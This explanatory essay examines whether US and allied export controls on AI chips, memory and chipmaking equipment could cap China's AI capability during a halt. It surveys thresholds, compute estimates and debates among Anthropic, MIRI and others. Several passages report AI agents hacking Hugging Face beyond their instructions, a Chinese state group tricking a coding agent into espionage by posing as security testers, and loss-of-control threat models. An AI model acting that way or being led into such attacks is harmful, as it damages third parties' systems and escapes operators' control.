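# Could export controls alone keep China below dangerous AI capability without its consent?

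## What do export controls on AI chips cover, and who has to enforce them?

Export controls forbid the sale or transfer of listed goods to certain countries or firms, or require a licence for it. Governments have long used them for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and to the machines that make such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules, decides on licences and investigates breaches. The Netherlands and Japan have related controls on the chipmaking machines their own firms sell.

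The rules also matter to people who want to halt the development of AI beyond a dangerous level, because a halt looks fragile if China doesn't join. If the few countries that supply advanced chips can already limit China's computing power, a halt could perhaps hold without China's agreement. How plausible this is depends first on which goods the controls cover and who enforces them.

### Why AI needs special chips

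A large AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model in batches and adjusts the parameters slightly after each one. Almost all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first built for video games, suit this work because they do thousands of similar calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time but can switch between very different tasks. Google designs its own chips for the same arithmetic.

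Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and has become the usual yardstick, can perform about 10^15 of them a second at its peak. If a developer gets a third of that rate in practice, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 more than 9,000 years and a cluster of 100,000 about 35 days. Access to a handful of chips therefore matters far less than access to very many. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained on roughly 25,000 GPUs and reports expert estimates that a single leading model could take millions by 2030. Compute is the general word for this computing power, whether it is used to train models, run them or experiment with them.

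### One chip from design to data centre

Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States, where AMD and Google also design their AI chips. All three depend on specialised software that turns a circuit into manufacturing instructions, and American firms, chiefly Cadence and Synopsys, lead that market. The US government could block the design step without other countries' help.

Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, which means Taiwan's government could block manufacturing. TSMC builds up each chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For every layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the disc, and other machines then etch material away or deposit more. Finer patterns make smaller transistors, which allow more calculations for the same area and electricity. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print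 the finest layers, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells them. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines come from ASML and from Nikon and Canon in Japan. A factory without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, as several coarse stencils can build up a detailed picture. CSIS notes that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, reached a 7-nanometre process this way in 2022, further than experts had thought possible. The extra exposures take time and spoil more chips.

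The Dutch government could therefore block exports of EUV lithography machines. Japan and the United States can each restrict much of the remaining chipmaking equipment, Japan through Tokyo Electron and others, and the United States through Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. ASML also depends on an American subsidiary for its light sources.

The bare processor is still of little use for a large model, because it would spend most of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor, supplies data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, so the South Korean government could block most of the supply. TSMC or a specialist packaging firm joins the memory to the processor, a server maker builds the result into a computer, and the computer goes to a data centre. The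 country that hosts the data centre then also has some control over how the chips are used, as does the operator, who may rent them over the internet to a customer in another country.

### What the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out the first rules, which added high-performance chips and computers containing them to the US list of controlled goods. Sending them to China now required a licence, and most applications faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to.

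Export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came later than those on processors. A Chinese company that designs its own AI processor doesn't need Nvidia, but it does need HBM, and for two years it could buy HBM abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) formally closed that gap in December 2024.

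Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to limit China's longer-term ability to replace imported chips with its own. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the 2022 rules required a licence to supply any factory in China making processors with modern three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or storage memory with at least 128 layers. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for foreign-owned factories, such as the ones Samsung and SK Hynix run in China, were reviewed case by case. The rules also barred American citizens and companies from supporting advanced production in China without a licence, including the engineers who install and service the machines.

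The last kind of control names firms instead of goods. Under the Entity List, the US government's blacklist, a supplier needs a licence to send a listed firm items that it could otherwise ship freely. The bureau added 140 names in December 2024 alone, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. A listed firm can get around the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 the bureau extended them to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended this rule that November, after a trade truce with Beijing, and a 2026 notice described in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* prolongs the suspension.

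### How a performance threshold works

Export controls identify advanced chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 16,000. Multiplying by bit length prevents manufacturers from changing the score by quoting a different precision, because a chip typically does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, which leaves the product the same.

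Analysts use total processing performance (TPP) to add up mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 counts as 0.15 of an H100.

Manufacturers design chips to fall just below the control limits. In 2022 the rule covered chips that reached both a TPP of 4,800 and a set speed for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower links, and sold it legally in China. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough for a chip to be controlled. It also added a test of performance per square millimetre to catch smaller chips that buyers could combine. Nvidia then offered the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400.

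TPP also leaves out memory. The H200 has practically the same TPP as the H100, but its memory is larger and faster, so it runs big models noticeably quicker. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales to China, therefore requires both a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit.

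### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

US law covers an H100 shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai, even though the chip never enters the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a good made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it is made in a factory whose essential equipment is. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can apply even to a good with no American parts. Since practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, the rule lets Washington claim jurisdiction over TSMC's output and Korean memory. A company that ignores the rule risks fines and, worse for a chipmaker, losing access to American machines, spare parts and software.

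After finding that Chinese chipmakers were still buying equipment from outside the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its jurisdiction in December 2024 to foreign machines that merely contain a chip made with American tools. It also told exporters to treat the presence of any chip as a warning sign that the rule applies, and nearly every modern machine contains one.

The new equipment rules mostly exempt exporters in a list of countries whose governments have the legal power to control such machines themselves. The list includes the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. Stopping exports of ASML's machines to China therefore depends on the Dutch government, which has withheld licences for EUV exports there since 2019.

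Day-to-day enforcement falls mostly on companies. An exporter must classify its product, find out who the customer is and stop if something looks wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out such checks for chip factories and packaging firms, which may not know where a client's chips will end up. The bureau's inspectors can visit a buyer, but in China they need Beijing's cooperation. Under a policy the bureau announced in 2022, if a check is refused and has not taken place after 60 days, the buyer goes on a list of unverified parties, and after a further 60-day process it can be added to the Entity List. Other governments have their own reasons to be lax or strict, and the US can only press them. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may respond with import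 restrictions if they tolerate evasion.

### The rules since 2022

- October 2022: The bureau imposes the first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and tightens restrictions on 28 Chinese entities already on the blacklist.
- 2023: Japan and the Netherlands introduce licences for more of their chipmaking equipment. In October the US tightens its chip thresholds, and it widens the licence requirement to about 40 countries and to firms headquartered in China wherever they operate.
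- December 2024: The US adds HBM, more equipment and the two new foreign direct product rules.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the parameters of some unpublished models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May as the date from which companies generally had to comply.
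- April and May 2025: The Trump administration demands a licence for Nvidia's H20, then allows sales again over the summer. In May it announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: The bureau moves the H200 and comparable chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. President Trump had announced the sales in December, in return for a 25% fee to the government, as JD Supra (2026) recounts.
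- November 2026: A new rule covers remote access, the renting of chips in foreign data centres, and adds licence requirements for five countries. It also formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips survives.

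### What the controls were for

The official reasons for the controls are mainly military. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips and to develop AI for nuclear and missile design, faster battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The controls also cover civilian buyers, because the bureau held that China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes it too hard to tell who will use a chip for what. Three weeks before the bureau issued the controls, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in a speech that the broader strategy was to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips.

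The reasons given for later controls are closer to the concerns of people who want a halt. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that large AI models could make cyberweapons and biological or chemical weapons easier to develop. The November 2026 rule aims to undermine the ability of firms from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

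No export control sets a level of AI capability that China must not reach, and none restrains AI development in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule requires, among other conditions for H200 exports, that shipments of a chip to China stay at or below half of what American customers have received. If American purchases double, the quantity that China may buy also doubles. Such a condition can protect a lead, but it puts no fixed limit on how many chips China can accumulate.

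## Why might China's consent to a halt be unnecessary?

The usual objection to a halt is that if only the United States stopped, Chinese developers would still reach the dangerous systems, though later. Getting China to stop too would require negotiating an agreement and checking that both sides kept to it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, thinks a full global pause is unlikely because the checking would be so hard, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

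The countries that control the chip supply might not need China's consent to a halt, because they could stop their own AI development and deny China the chips it would need to continue.

### The argument in seven premises

Different people defend different parts of the full argument, often for purposes other than a halt. The argument concerns the controlling countries, meaning the United States and the allies whose firms supply advanced chips, memory and chipmaking equipment.

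1. Dangerous AI needs compute above some level. A developer with less cannot build it, however good its engineers are. The premise would fall if a system trained on modest compute proved dangerous, or if Chinese models already had the capabilities that the halt aims to prevent.
2. The controlling countries can deny China that much compute. They can refuse to sell new chips but cannot take back old ones, so the premise is false if China's existing stock is already large enough.
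3. Leaks stay small. Chips reach Chinese developers through smuggling and through remote access to data centres abroad. "Small" has to mean small compared with the level in premise 1. A leak that is trivial next to American compute could still be too big.
4. China cannot make up the difference with its own chips. Chinese factories don't have to match TSMC to break this premise. They only have to turn out enough chips, over all the years of the halt, for one dangerous training run.
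5. Better methods and copied models do not bring the dangerous level within China's reach. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. A developer can also take a short cut through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The premise breaks if the compute needed for a dangerous system falls to what China has.
6. The controls last as long as the halt. A halt might have to go on for many years, and any of several governments could relax its rules in that time. Washington's decision in January 2026 to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 is an early example.
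7. Beijing has no response that defeats the purpose. It might retaliate until the controlling countries gave way, or do something as dangerous as the AI that they were trying to prevent.

Premises 2 to 5 together require that the chips China buys, smuggles, rents and makes add up to less than the level in premise 1, even after allowing for better methods and copying. Premises 6 and 7 require this to remain true for as long as the halt lasts.

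The conclusion depends on all seven premises, so a person can be fairly confident of each one and still doubt the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has an 80% chance of being true and that they are independent. The chance that all seven are true is then about 21%. The premises are probably correlated to some extent, since a government that lets its controls lapse is also likely to police smuggling badly, and that would make the combined chance somewhat higher.

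The premises concern only what China can do, which is their appeal, while most models of an AI race also consider what each side wants. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes one such model, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players decide whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, which the preprint calls "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, this situation ends in the model when the laggard raises its own estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be, not when its chip supply is cut. Someone who accepts the seven premises could reply that a laggard without enough chips cannot sprint. The reply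 works only if the chip shortage is absolute, because if China is merely slower, its willingness to stop matters again.

### A lead is different from a cap

Most defenders of export controls are defending a lead, which is how many months one country's best models are ahead of another's. The seven premises require a cap, a fixed level of capability that a country cannot reach whatever others do. A lead is not enough because a country that is behind can still reach the same level later.

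In the better of the two scenarios in Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), the United States tightens its export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. American developers release much more capable models that year, and China gets similar capabilities in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic presents this as success, and for its purposes it is. But if one of those 2028 models were above the dangerous level, China would also be above it by about 2030, even if the controls worked as intended.

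Evidence about the present gap has the same limitation. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from a non-profit that gives career advice, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute. This is some evidence that a shortage of chips holds China back, but also that Chinese developers keep reaching the levels American developers reached half a year earlier. The 16-fold ratio, like the American limit on H200 shipments, is only relative, and it would stay the same if both countries doubled their compute.

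Falling training costs make it harder to cap China's capability than to keep a lead over it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $10 billion to train would cost about $600 million two years later. He also wrote that a smuggling operation can hide $1 billion of economic activity but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. American developers can keep a lead despite this trend because they also train more cheaply and spend the savings on better models, but a cap would fail unless the controls tightened every year to match.

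If the United States halts while China keeps working, the American lead shrinks every month. A 12-month lead allows a pause of about 12 months before China draws level, or somewhat longer if China moves more slowly without American models to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this following "drafting", a cycling term for saving effort by riding behind someone else. Drafting includes distillation, buying older training data cheaply, reading about techniques that American developers have already proven, and theft. The newsletter estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't draft.

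Drafting is perhaps the best reason to think that a lead could become something like a cap. If the controlling countries halted just below the dangerous level, China could draft behind them up to that point but would have to take the last step without a leader to follow. That would probably take more time and compute. But the estimate gives no reason to think China would fail, because a country moving at half speed still gets there in twice the time.

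Evidence that export controls alone could cap China's AI capability would have to show how much compute China can obtain in total, how much a dangerous system needs, and how fast both quantities are changing.

### Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei came closest to claiming a cap on China's AI capability in his 2025 essay. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both the United States and China. If it couldn't, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, with such AI only in the United States and its allies. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many chips.

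This supports the first four premises fairly directly. A country can't build the system with fewer than a certain number of chips, and the controls can keep China below that number. Smugglers might get tens of thousands of chips, but a million would be physically difficult to move, and China's own chips would not compete with American designs soon. Amodei put the second premise more strongly in an interview with Axios, quoted by the financial website Finviz: "We really can cut off the supply chain." He added that doing so would give "the time and the buffer" to deal with the dangers.

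Amodei did not claim that the limit would last. He said it was unclear whether the unipolar world would endure, but hoped it might because AI systems could help build better ones, turning a temporary lead into a lasting one. This would require the leader to keep developing AI, so it does not help someone who wants a halt. Amodei also wrote that the controls were meant to deny China military dominance while leaving it the benefits of AI in science and medicine, and were not a way to avoid competing with it.

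In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic is more cautious about the third and fifth premises. It attributes China's closeness to the frontier (the most capable AI models in existence at a given time) partly to talent, but mostly to two channels that current policy leaves open. Chinese developers get compute through smuggled chips and rented data centres in South-East Asia, and they distil American models by collecting their outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic thinks these leaks are large today but that better enforcement could make them small. It also argues that the two channels are linked, since a developer needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. It thinks better methods multiply the effect of compute but can't replace it, because finding them takes many experiments and every experiment takes chips. This is a sound reason to expect the country with more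 compute to stay ahead, but the other country's methods can still improve.

Anthropic claims little even about duration, writing that the chance to secure a 12-to-24-month lead may not last long. It wants the lead because it thinks democracies should set the rules for AI, a close race would push developers in both countries to skip safety work, and talks with Beijing go better from a position of strength.

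In the autumn of 2026, Amodei combined these arguments with a proposal to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for his change of view. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He proposed "pacing", which he distinguished from halting. Developers would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would check. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

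In Amodei's plan, export controls give democracies time to slow AI development, but they don't replace China's agreement. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington sell China neither powerful AI chips nor chipmaking equipment, and reports that he also wants a crackdown on smuggling and remote access. He wants to "keep democracies’ AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The Indian Express reports that Amodei thinks any meaningful slowdown will eventually need coordination between Washington and Beijing, that American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese ones are free to advance, and that a wider lead over the next three to five years would make room for negotiation. He lists four levels of possible agreement, from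 a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He opposes a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

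Only the first of those reasons concerns China, so proving all seven premises would answer it but not the other two. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the first reason as an objection to pausing without China. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that the remaining risk is manageable. He would like Amodei to state plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it.

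### Slowing down without a deal

Several other writers conclude that the United States could do a good deal on its own. ChinaTalk makes the most explicit case, writing that its findings strengthen the argument for regulating without necessarily having an agreement with China. It considers two policies. Under the first, the government restricts what developers may use, such as their compute or their use of AI to automate research. This would shrink the American lead, but less than one might expect. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips falls back by only a fraction of a step. Under the second policy, developers keep building but hold new models back for longer tests. If learning from American models is worth six months to China and American developers delay their releases by six months, Chinese developers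 also lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander makes a similar argument from compute alone. He equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, and considers the cost of safety rules too small to matter beside it. The speaker in the 80,000 Hours podcast wants to make current systems safe before anyone builds stronger ones, and responds to fears that China would catch up by saying it keeps pace only with American help. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the lead to gain more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, also wants the United States to build a lead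 and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*.

These arguments are about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up. They are a fairly good answer to the common claim that any slowdown hands victory to China, at least for a delay of some months. An open-ended halt would use up the whole lead and continue after it was gone. Alexander's own account of Chinese strategy allows for this, since he describes Beijing as accepting a gap of one to two years for about a decade while it builds up its chip industry.

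### Belfield and MIRI

Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, has proposed something closer to a lasting system of denial. His 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI describes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and members would not export advanced chips to uncertified countries. The agreement could start without China, which would then have to choose between accepting the rules and going without the chips. Belfield thus relies on the first two premises, but he uses denial to persuade countries to join. He doesn't propose a halt, since one of his other institutions is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models.

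The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that does want a halt, takes the opposite view and holds that a halt must include China. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months. In 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty under which the two countries would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and tracks chips. Six months is close to current estimates of the American lead, and it is roughly what a lone pause would gain if controls only delay China. MIRI also wants to set its limit far below the size of today's largest training runs. The lower the limit, the less compute China needs to exceed it, so the second premise is harder to satisfy for MIRI's kind of halt than for one that forbids only much larger systems.

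### Who gains from the controls

The companies that argue about chip exports have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers whose open-weight models anyone can download and run, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out after the September essay, according to Stan. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to go public while describing a possible $30 trillion market. In its May paper, Anthropic asks Washington not only for chip controls but also to act against distillation and promote exports of American AI, both of which would help its sales.

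Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it can't sell controlled chips in China. TechRadar notes that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the White House for permission to sell there. Nvidia and Anthropic had already disagreed by March 2025, when Semafor's *anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure american ai dominance* contrasted Anthropic's support for stronger controls with the stance of Nvidia and Microsoft. When Washington moved to allow H200 sales in January 2026, Amodei called the idea "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported.

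Anthropic's case rests heavily on China's dependence on American chips and models. A company's interest in a claim doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to look for independent figures on that dependence. Neither Anthropic nor Nvidia has a commercial reason to want a halt. Anthropic could no longer train better models to sell, and Nvidia would probably lose orders from its largest customers.

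## What counts as dangerous capability, and how close are Chinese systems to it?

Export controls could replace China's consent only if there is a level of capability that China must not reach and can't reach without more chips. That level depends on which danger a halt should prevent, and people who want a halt worry about three different ones. The first is misuse, where someone uses an AI system to attack computer networks or to develop biological or chemical weapons. The second is automated AI research, where AI systems improve AI with little human help, so that progress becomes too fast for anyone to check each new generation. The third is loss of control, where AI systems pursue goals nobody wanted and are capable enough to stop people from correcting them.

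MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is mainly about loss of control. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive misuse but might not survive AI that escapes human control. They want the halt to start before AI can automate AI research, because they expect that such AI could lead to far more capable systems within months or a few years.

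### Cyberattacks and weapons

American developers already treat some of their models as too dangerous for general release because of their cyberattack capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into a working attack. Anthropic reports that the model let Firefox fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US government went further in June, when the Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

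A Chinese developer has since restricted a model for similar reasons. In August, the Beijing company Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Chip controls also can't stop Chinese hackers from using American models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations and attributed it, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had tricked Anthropic's coding agent by presenting the work as defensive security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a small number of the break-ins succeeded. They add that the attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords, which ordinary good practice would remove. That is less reassuring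 for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

The danger from biological weapons is harder to judge. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that leading models first matched experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded them by up to 60%. Chinese models have probably matched experts too, since they are less than a year behind on most tests, but making a weapon takes much more than answering questions. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did. The test measured how readily the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. Anthropic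 found that only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation by 2025, and none of the three had covered chemical, biological or nuclear risks.

### Automated research and loss of control

American models already do part of the work of AI research, which was one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down. Public tests of Chinese models don't measure this ability directly. The closest tests use long programming tasks, on which Chinese models do worse than their scores on exam questions would suggest. But a model that writes good code may still be poor at choosing which experiment to run.

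There is even less to measure for loss of control. Woodward and Rogoyski dispute the claim, made by much of the press, that OpenAI's agents went rogue when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They say the models followed their instructions, which were to find complex paths through a computer system, and that OpenAI had not isolated them properly. They see the same tendency in the Chinese company Moonshot's warning that its model Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for a user when an instruction is ambiguous. If they are right, models at today's level can already do harm when their operators fail to contain them. MIRI is worried instead about a system that could permanently disempower people, which neither country has built. A cap aimed at loss of control therefore has to be set by guesswork, without the existing models that a cap aimed at cyber misuse can refer to.

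### How a danger becomes a training limit

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so proposals for a halt usually limit the compute that goes into training. In principle, the limit would be some way below the smallest training run that has produced a dangerous capability or come close. This method can give an imprecise limit for cyberattacks, but it doesn't work for loss of control because there is no such run.

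Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They acknowledge that nobody knows what size of run would produce a particularly dangerous model, and they choose low limits because setting them too high could do enormous harm. They estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model, which puts both above the proposed ban threshold. The largest runs are much bigger. Outside estimates for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI trained in 2025, are around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the threshold.

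Export controls alone have no hope of keeping China below thresholds this low. If developers get a third of an H100's peak speed, as in the earlier calculation, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 35 days. DeepSeek has already used four times that much compute. To deal with small stocks of chips, the treaty forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would need about six years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the rule would work if it were enforced. But enforcing it in China would require inspectors there, and therefore China's consent. Controls alone have a better chance of holding China below a much higher limit, such as 10^27 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s would need nearly a year to reach.

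Governments would also have to keep lowering any such limit as methods improve. Scher and colleagues expect developers to get more capability from 10^24 FLOP by the time a treaty takes effect than they do now.

Another difficulty is that a model can improve a good deal after pre-training, the large run that people usually count, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model with examples, feedback and practice on tasks. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". A limit on pre-training would not distinguish between the two models, even though Z.ai presented the newer one's hacking skills as an advance. MIRI's limit covers all training, which is sounder but harder to check, because a developer can divide post-training into many small sessions.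 A developer can also start from another company's open-weight model, without using its own compute for the training that company has already done.

The size of the final training run also leaves out the compute used for experiments. Developers first test many ideas on smaller models, and most of the ideas fail. Two companies could train models with the same number of FLOP and get quite different results because one had enough compute to run a hundred times as many trials.

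Finally, running a trained model takes compute, and this is where the three dangers differ most. A hacker may need only a few copies of a model, while a developer automating its research needs very many copies working at once, plus chips for the experiments they propose. A chip shortage should therefore slow automated research much more than misuse. The effect on loss of control is less clear, because it depends on whether a dangerous system could emerge from a single training run or only after a long period of automated research.

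### How far behind Chinese models are

CAISI measures the gap with a method that school examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from all the results together. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when the two are equal and approaches 100% as ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. It then fits a trend line through the best American models' scores and finds when that line passed the Chinese model's score.

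In May 2026 CAISI scored DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. At those scores, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own published results suggested a gap of about two months.

The choice of tests explains most of this disagreement. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they got 44% and 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, which makes its figure more credible than the developer's. But Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, objects that both CAISI and Epoch AI give models only a simple set of tools for programming tasks, while developers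 train them to work with more elaborate software such as Claude Code. That could distort the comparison, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

CAISI found a smaller gap when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On PortBench, CAISI measured GLM-5.2's coding well below that of Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed it was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

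Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January, or 8 points on the index. The two figures don't match well, because the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points takes nearly seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart, also differ by about 8 points.

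One likely reason is that "months behind" can be measured in different ways. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, counts back from a model's release to the first closed model that scored as high. This puts GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index, 3.4 months behind, because GPT-5.4 had reached the same score in the spring. But by the time GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers trend lines like CAISI's because they don't depend on when particular models were released, but concedes that they hide sudden jumps. Small differences between published gaps therefore mean little unless the gaps were measured the same way.

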